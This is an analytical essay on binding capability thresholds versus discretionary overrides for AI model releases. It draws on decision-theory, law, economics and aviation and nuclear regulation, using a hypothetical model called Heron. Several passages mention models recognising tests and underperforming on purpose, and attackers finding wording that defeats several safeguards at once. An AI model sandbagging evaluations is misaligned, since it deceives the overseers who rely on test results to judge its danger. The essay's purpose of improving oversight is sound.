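A binding threshold, whether in a law or a company's policy, takes a decision away from people who know the case. One argument for it is that a rule may predict danger better than experts do. Another is that people who lose money by waiting may misuse the freedom to decide. Advocates often make both arguments at once, but evidence for one does not support the other.

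The accuracy argument rests on the studies that followed Meehl's book, in which formulas usually matched or beat experts who had at least as much information. Most of those experts gained nothing from a wrong answer. A college counsellor, for example, earned no more for predicting high grades. The studies therefore show how well people combine facts when they have no stake in the answer, not how they behave when a product launch depends on it. The incentive argument would stand even if the experts had done better in every comparison, because the biologists at Heron's company might know exactly how dangerous the model is and still work for an executive who wants to sell it.

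### Why well-meaning executives may need a binding rule

The incentive argument applies even when decision-makers have good motives. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can get worse results by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule, even if it shares its citizens' goals and knows what its actions will do. This happens because people anticipate the government's choices and act on them beforehand.

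One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses stand there, however, dams are worth their cost, so the government will build them. People build there because they expect this. The government ends up paying for avoidable dams, although each of its decisions was sensible at the time. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

Milton Friedman had earlier argued for rules on the ground that policymakers know too little about the size and timing of their policies' effects. Kydland and Prescott stress that their own argument does not depend on ignorance. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that their argument does not depend on greed or conflicting interests either.

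Something similar could happen inside an AI company. Suppose a product team can build Heron's biology safeguards during training, which delays the launch slightly. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the launch then brings benefits of 90 and expected harm of 5. If the team skips the safeguards, launching immediately brings benefits of 100 and expected harm of 60. Holding Heron back until someone adds the safeguards brings benefits of 35 and expected harm of 5.

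If the safeguards are missing when training ends, a chief executive who counts the full harm will launch, because launching yields a net 40 and waiting yields a net 30. The team cares only about the launch's benefits and foresees her choice, so it skips the safeguards. Under a binding threshold, skipping them would leave the team with 35 instead of 90, so it would build them, and the net result would be 85 instead of 40.

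The team in this example can predict that the chief executive will grant an override, so the rule has the same effect as no rule. She is not "stupid or evil", and Kydland and Prescott say their case for rules does not depend on policymakers who are. Overrides are safer for facts the team cannot influence, such as a fault in an outsider's test, than for missing safeguards and an approaching launch date. A company that launches several models a year can also hold one back at a loss so that its teams take the policy seriously next time.

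Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everyone notices a deviation, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that new monetary and fiscal rules could take effect only after a two-year delay. That delay is too long for AI. If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about a hundredfold in two years. A company could instead apply a weaker threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. Anthropic eased its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under this rule, the eased standard would have applied only to later models.

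### Numbers fixed early and standards judged late

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the difference is that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. In this sense, Heron's threshold of 60 is a rule, and OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is a standard.

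Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply, so the choice between them depends partly on how many cases there are. If a sound numerical threshold costs $10 million more to develop than the phrase "sufficiently minimize" but saves $500,000 in arguments over each release, it pays for itself after 20 releases. A single company might take years to make that many releases, and the test could be obsolete by then. A threshold shared across the industry would reach 20 releases much sooner.

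Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily work out beforehand how it applies to them. While they are still training the model, Heron's developers can plan better for a limit of 60 than for a committee's later view of what is sufficient.

Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when lawmakers settle its content. Fixed thresholds therefore don't have to be crude, though critics often object that they are. A company could write down in advance how to rescore a test after a leak and how to count cheating, and the result would still be a rule. Only unforeseen problems would need fresh judgment.

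Company policies also differ from ordinary legal standards in who applies them. OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, which is like letting a driver decide whether his own speed was reasonable. Replacing the standard with a number, or having someone else apply the standard, would reduce this conflict of interest.

### Meehl's conditions and model releases

Parole and bail decisions roughly meet Recht's reconstruction of the conditions under which Meehl's result holds. AI releases meet them poorly, partly because there are far fewer cases. New York City's study of judges covered 251,917 arraignments in three years. If a dozen AI companies each released four frontier models a year, there would be 144 releases in the same period, and the models would differ from one another far more than most defendants' files do.

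Measuring outcomes is a bigger problem. For most released defendants, courts learn within months whether they return. A model might contribute to an attack years after its release, and investigators might never learn that it had. If 50 models over a threshold were released and none caused a catastrophe, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The clean record might also reflect good safeguards, and would then be of little help in deciding where the threshold should be. If a model is never released, nobody can observe what its release would have caused.

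Researchers could instead use less severe events that are common enough to count, such as successful jailbreaks or misuse attempts that a company detects. The counts could show whether safeguards perform as the company predicted, but not how often an attempt would end in mass deaths.

Meehl's problem also assumes that new cases resemble old ones, but AI models change within months, and so does the world around them. Koessler and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many malicious people want to use a model, what else they can do, and how well prepared society is. A score of 68 could therefore become less worrying after a government stockpiles vaccines, or more worrying after a supplier starts selling laboratory kits that are easier to use.

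Developers and models can also influence evaluation results. A prisoner cannot change his age or past convictions to improve his risk score, although an officer can skew an answer about employment. A developer can train a model on material that resembles the test, or put little effort into eliciting its capabilities. The model may also recognise the test and perform below its ability. If stronger models are better at this, a more dangerous model could score lower than a safer one, and a release threshold could then block the safer model and allow the more dangerous one.

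Finally, Meehl's comparison counts errors and averages them, which suits a parole board with thousands of cases. Suppose that, over 100 release decisions, one method causes 20 needless delays, and a second causes four needless delays and one disaster as bad as 50 delays. The second method is right 95 per cent of the time and the first only 80 per cent, but the first does far less damage (equivalent to 20 delays, against 54). Errors can be weighted by severity, but the average then depends on how often disasters happen, which nobody can measure because they are so rare.

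None of this shows that experts are good at predicting which models are dangerous. They also lack data on outcomes and face the same changing conditions. Meehl's evidence therefore gives little reason either to bind AI companies or to trust their judgment. The case for binding has to rest on incentives and on the relative harm of the two kinds of error.

### Rules that no outcomes have tested

A capability threshold is a mechanical rule, but it is not actuarial, because it isn't derived from recorded outcomes. Heron's biologists chose 60 correct answers by estimating what level of skill would be dangerous. They had no records of attacks by people who had used models scoring 55 or 65.

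Rules that nobody has fitted to outcomes can still predict well, which partly supports using such a threshold. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares ways of predicting how teachers would later rate psychology students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated with the teachers' ratings at 0.19, although that figure covers only 23 of the 111 students. A formula fitted to half the students and tested on the others reached 0.38. A formula that gave equal weight to grades, test scores and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48.

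Dawes also considers cases where nobody can measure the outcome. An admissions committee might care about a student's fulfilment in the profession 20 years later, but it cannot wait that long or define fulfilment precisely. The committee can still be fairly confident that intelligence and past achievement help. Dawes suggests adding up such indicators instead of weighing them intuitively.

AI companies are in a similar position. Their biologists can be fairly confident that a model is more dangerous if it is better at fixing failed experiments and designing DNA, provided it isn't hiding its ability. Adding up scores from several tests of such skills would probably rank models more consistently than a committee's overall impression. Dawes's findings give less support to a threshold on a single test, because his rules did well largely by combining different kinds of evidence.

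Ranking models is also easier than deciding where to draw the line. A college with 20 places can admit the 20 applicants with the highest totals without knowing how good a student has to be. But a company needs to know whether Heron is too dangerous, not just whether it is more dangerous than four other models. Dawes gives one example with a natural cut-off. Couples recorded how often they made love and how often they argued, and only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. The researchers could check that cut-off against what the couples said about their marriages, but nobody has a comparable check for Heron's 60.

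Dawes also describes bootstrapping, which fits a formula to an expert's past judgments instead of to outcomes. The formula keeps the expert's general policy and removes the inconsistency. Lewis Goldberg did this for 29 clinicians, and for 26 of them the formula's diagnoses were more accurate than the clinician's own. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could build such a formula from its own past assessments once it had made enough of them. But if the group had been too lenient before every launch, the formula would be too lenient as well.

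### Defendants, developers and the people at risk

Courts limit the force of risk scores largely to protect defendants. A defendant may spend years in prison because of how other people with similar records behaved, so he is entitled to argue that he is different. Heron has no comparable claim to a hearing. Nobody goes to prison if the model stays unreleased, though its company loses revenue and customers have to wait.

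Developers still deserve protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Amodei wants any law to include it. But that protection doesn't entitle a company to have officials disregard its model's evaluation score because the company believes the model is special.

A developer is also in a much better position than Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant who could not examine the program that rated him high risk. Heron's company chose the test and holds all the records, while the people an attack might kill can't examine the test and have no part in the decision. A prosecutor at a bail hearing can argue for public safety before a judge who has no financial stake in the result, but everyone at a company's release meeting may work for the company. Patients who would benefit from research done with Heron are absent too, but the company's wish to sell the model works in their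 favour.

Koessler and colleagues mention several ways other industries take account of people at risk. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Consent from those affected is another possible criterion, but it is impractical for a biological weapon that could spread anywhere. It is much easier to consult people about a general threshold than about one model in the week before its launch, which is a reason to settle the threshold early.

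In sentencing, the objections to a binding score were weakest when the score could only make a judge more lenient, because defendants would suffer from a wrongly harsh decision. By the same reasoning, a binding score for AI releases is easier to justify when it can only make a company more cautious, because the public bears most of the harm from a wrongly released model.

Equal treatment is one legal argument for strict rules that applies fairly directly to AI releases. Two companies whose models pose the same danger should face the same restrictions, just as similar defendants should get similar sentences. Treating them equally requires a shared test and equal effort to elicit each model's capabilities. Otherwise, a company would face looser restrictions if its evaluators tried less hard.

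### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Amodei proposes to model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can use them. A manufacturer that cannot meet one of the FAA's requirements can ask for an exemption, but the agency decides whether to grant it. This part of the comparison works well for AI because companies could not approve their own exemptions.

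The engineering behind aircraft certification is harder to copy. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is too strict to check by waiting for crashes. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to fly a billion hours. So engineers estimate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 flight-hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in ten billion.

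A company can't multiply the failure rates of its safeguards in this way, because an attacker can keep looking for wording that defeats several at once. If Heron's refusals and a separate filter each stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests, multiplying gives a combined failure rate of 1 per cent. But the filter may stop almost none of the requests that such an attacker gets past the refusals, and close to 10 per cent would then get through.

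Nuclear regulation offers a way to combine a firm limit with judgment. Koessler and colleagues explain that British rules set one limit above which a risk is unacceptable and a lower one below which it is broadly acceptable. If a risk falls between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For Heron, a score above 80 could block release, a score below 40 could allow it, and a score in between could require more safeguards. Critics find "grossly disproportionate" vague, and someone outside the company would again need to apply it.

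Aviation and nuclear rules also allow departures in emergencies. An American pilot who has to act immediately may deviate from the flight rules as far as necessary, and must report the deviation in writing if the FAA asks. Operators of an American nuclear plant may depart from its licence limits when this is immediately necessary to protect the public and they see no adequate alternative within those limits. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure, and the plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour.

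These exceptions do little to justify a company releasing a model because a rival is about to release one. They exist to protect people in emergencies that leave only minutes to act, and a pilot's emergency powers do not let a manufacturer sell an uncertified aircraft. The closest equivalents in AI are shutting down a misbehaving model without waiting for a committee, or giving defenders a restricted cyber model during a major attack. A policy could authorize both in advance and require a report the same day.

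Amodei himself thinks the comparison with aircraft may soon stop fitting. He expects that the most powerful systems could come to threaten all of humanity, like nuclear materials that could be made into weapons, and that this might call for stricter measures. Aviation has become safer partly because investigators learn from each crash, which doesn't work if the first accident is too large to recover from.

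### When an override pays

Even an expert with a conflict of interest may notice something the test missed, so the value of an override depends on how often it allows the release of harmless models and how often it allows the release of dangerous ones. In an invented example, 10 per cent of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 20 per cent of the rest.

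The test therefore flags 90 dangerous models and 180 harmless ones, so one third of the flagged models are dangerous. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs 50 times as much as needlessly delaying a harmless one. If overrides free a share *h* of the harmless flagged models and a share *d* of the dangerous ones, they save 180 × *h* and cost 50 × 90 × *d*. They pay only if

*h*/*d* > (50 × 90)/180 = 25

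A reviewer who releases half of the harmless models can therefore release at most 2 per cent of the dangerous ones. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Flagged models that are dangerous | Ratio *h*/*d* an override must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 25 |
| 1% of models are dangerous | 4% | 2.3 |
| 30% of models are dangerous | 66% | 96 |
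| Test flags only 5% of harmless models | 67% | 100 |
| Test flags only 50% of dangerous models | 22% | 14 |
| Bad release costs 10 times a delay | 33% | 5 |
| Bad release costs 1,000 times a delay | 33% | 500 |

The results depend heavily on the share of models that are dangerous, which nobody knows. If it were below about 0.4 per cent, releasing flagged models at random would be better than blocking them, and the threshold would be a mistake. Much of the disagreement about binding thresholds may stem from different estimates of this share and of the harm a bad release would do. The table also shows that a better test makes overrides harder to justify, because more of the models it flags are dangerous.

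The test passes 80 per cent of harmless models and 10 per cent of dangerous ones, a ratio of 8, which is well below the required 25. Releasing every flagged model that passed one independent retest would therefore do more harm than good. Requiring a model to pass two retests would release 64 per cent of the harmless flagged models and 1 per cent of the dangerous ones, a ratio of 64, provided the errors were independent.

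Commercial pressure can easily reverse the result. A reviewer who clears 60 per cent of the harmless models and 2 per cent of the dangerous ones avoids 108 delays but causes harm equivalent to 90. If pressure to launch leads her to clear 4 per cent of the dangerous ones, the harm doubles to 180. That is a difference of fewer than two models in the original thousand, which neither she nor her employer would be likely to notice.

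A reviewer needs much less skill to hold back models that passed the test. The test misses ten dangerous models and correctly passes 720 harmless ones. If releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, holding some of these models back does more good than harm when the reviewer catches dangerous models at more than 720/(50 × 10), or 1.44 times, the rate at which she delays harmless ones. OpenAI used this kind of discretion when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

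An override that allows only a restricted release is much easier to justify than one that allows a full release. If a company first offers a flagged model only to vetted customers and can withdraw it, a mistake might be as bad as 5 delays instead of 50, and the required ratio falls from 25 to 2.5. This does not apply if the company publishes the weights, because it cannot take them back.

### Comparing designs for overrides

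The next table applies several designs to the same thousand models. Where company reviewers may release flagged models, it assumes they release 60 per cent of the harmless ones and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. Where staff may hold back unflagged models, it assumes they hold back 30 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The outside body approves a release only after two independent clean retests. The costs exclude the expense of the reviews.

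| Design | Dangerous models released | Harmless models delayed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Threshold blocks, no overrides | 10 | 180 | 680 |
| Threshold blocks, and staff may hold back other models | 7 | 252 | 602 |
| Company may override the threshold | 19 | 72 | 1,022 |
| Outside body may approve overrides | 10.9 | 65 | 610 |

With these inputs, most of the benefit comes from the threshold, and the company's own overrides reduce that benefit. A threshold that can only block releases does about as well as outside approval if the company can also choose to hold back more models. A company could use both approaches. How the company's override ranks depends on how skilled the reviewers are assumed to be, and a reviewer with a ratio above 25 would improve on a strict threshold.

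Economic theory also supports letting someone outside the company check exceptions. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies a principal who delegates decisions to a better-informed agent with a bias towards doing more. For example, a company's headquarters might delegate spending decisions to a division manager who wants a bigger budget. If auditing the manager is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. He can spend freely up to a limit, but to spend more he must undergo an audit that establishes how much he needs.

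An AI developer resembles the manager in this model. It knows more than a regulator and wants to release more than is good for the public, but it does not want a catastrophe. Halac and Yared assume this kind of partial agreement. The audit improves the decisions it covers and keeps the manager from exaggerating his needs to get a larger budget.

Trade agreements work in a similar way. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how governments may set any tariff below a negotiated cap, but can exceed the cap only after verification that circumstances justify it.

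The theory fits AI less well on two points. Halac and Yared assume in their main model that an audit reveals the truth perfectly, whereas METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic left a range from 1.3 to 3. They also assume that the agent knows his own situation, which is one reason they find it wasteful to audit everyone, but a developer with poor elicitation may sincerely believe that its model is harmless. In the invented example, a perfect audit of a flagged model would be worth up to two-thirds of the cost of a delay. Auditing an unflagged model would be worth slightly more, because finding each of the ten missed dangers saves so much. An outside body should therefore check some models below the threshold too.

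The grounds for an exception need to be narrow. Halac and Yared cite Germany, which until 2010 could exceed its deficit limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The later version of the clause allowed this only for natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament had to approve its use along with a plan for reducing the excess. An AI policy could similarly allow an exception when test problems have leaked, and set a date by which the company must complete a new test or withdraw the model. Anthropic's exception for competitors became broader instead: it first required an extreme emergency, and later only that a rival was on track to pass a threshold.

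Outside approval also creates incentive problems. An evaluator that depends on the company for work may approve releases too readily, while an official whom the public will blame for an attack but not for a delay may be too cautious, much as Kentucky's judges were harsher before the law gave them some protection from blame. Fixed criteria, such as two clean retests, reduce both problems.

Published records of overrides are a weaker check. Meehl's answer to experts who claimed to see exceptions was to count how often they were right, but AI companies will make too few exceptions for such a count to be informative. If the reviewer clears 60 per cent of harmless flagged models and 2 per cent of dangerous ones, one override in 61 is bad. If the reviewer clears 4 per cent of dangerous ones, one in 31 is bad. At five overrides a year, a company would take 12 years on average to make a bad one at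 the lower rate and six at the higher rate, and the harm might not appear until later.

A record of overrides is more useful if each entry includes a prediction that outsiders can soon check. Heron's company might predict that its filters will stop at least 95 per cent of an outside team's attacks over the next 90 days. If its predictions keep failing, the board or a regulator can withdraw its power to override evaluation results long before anyone could judge its decisions by the number of disasters.
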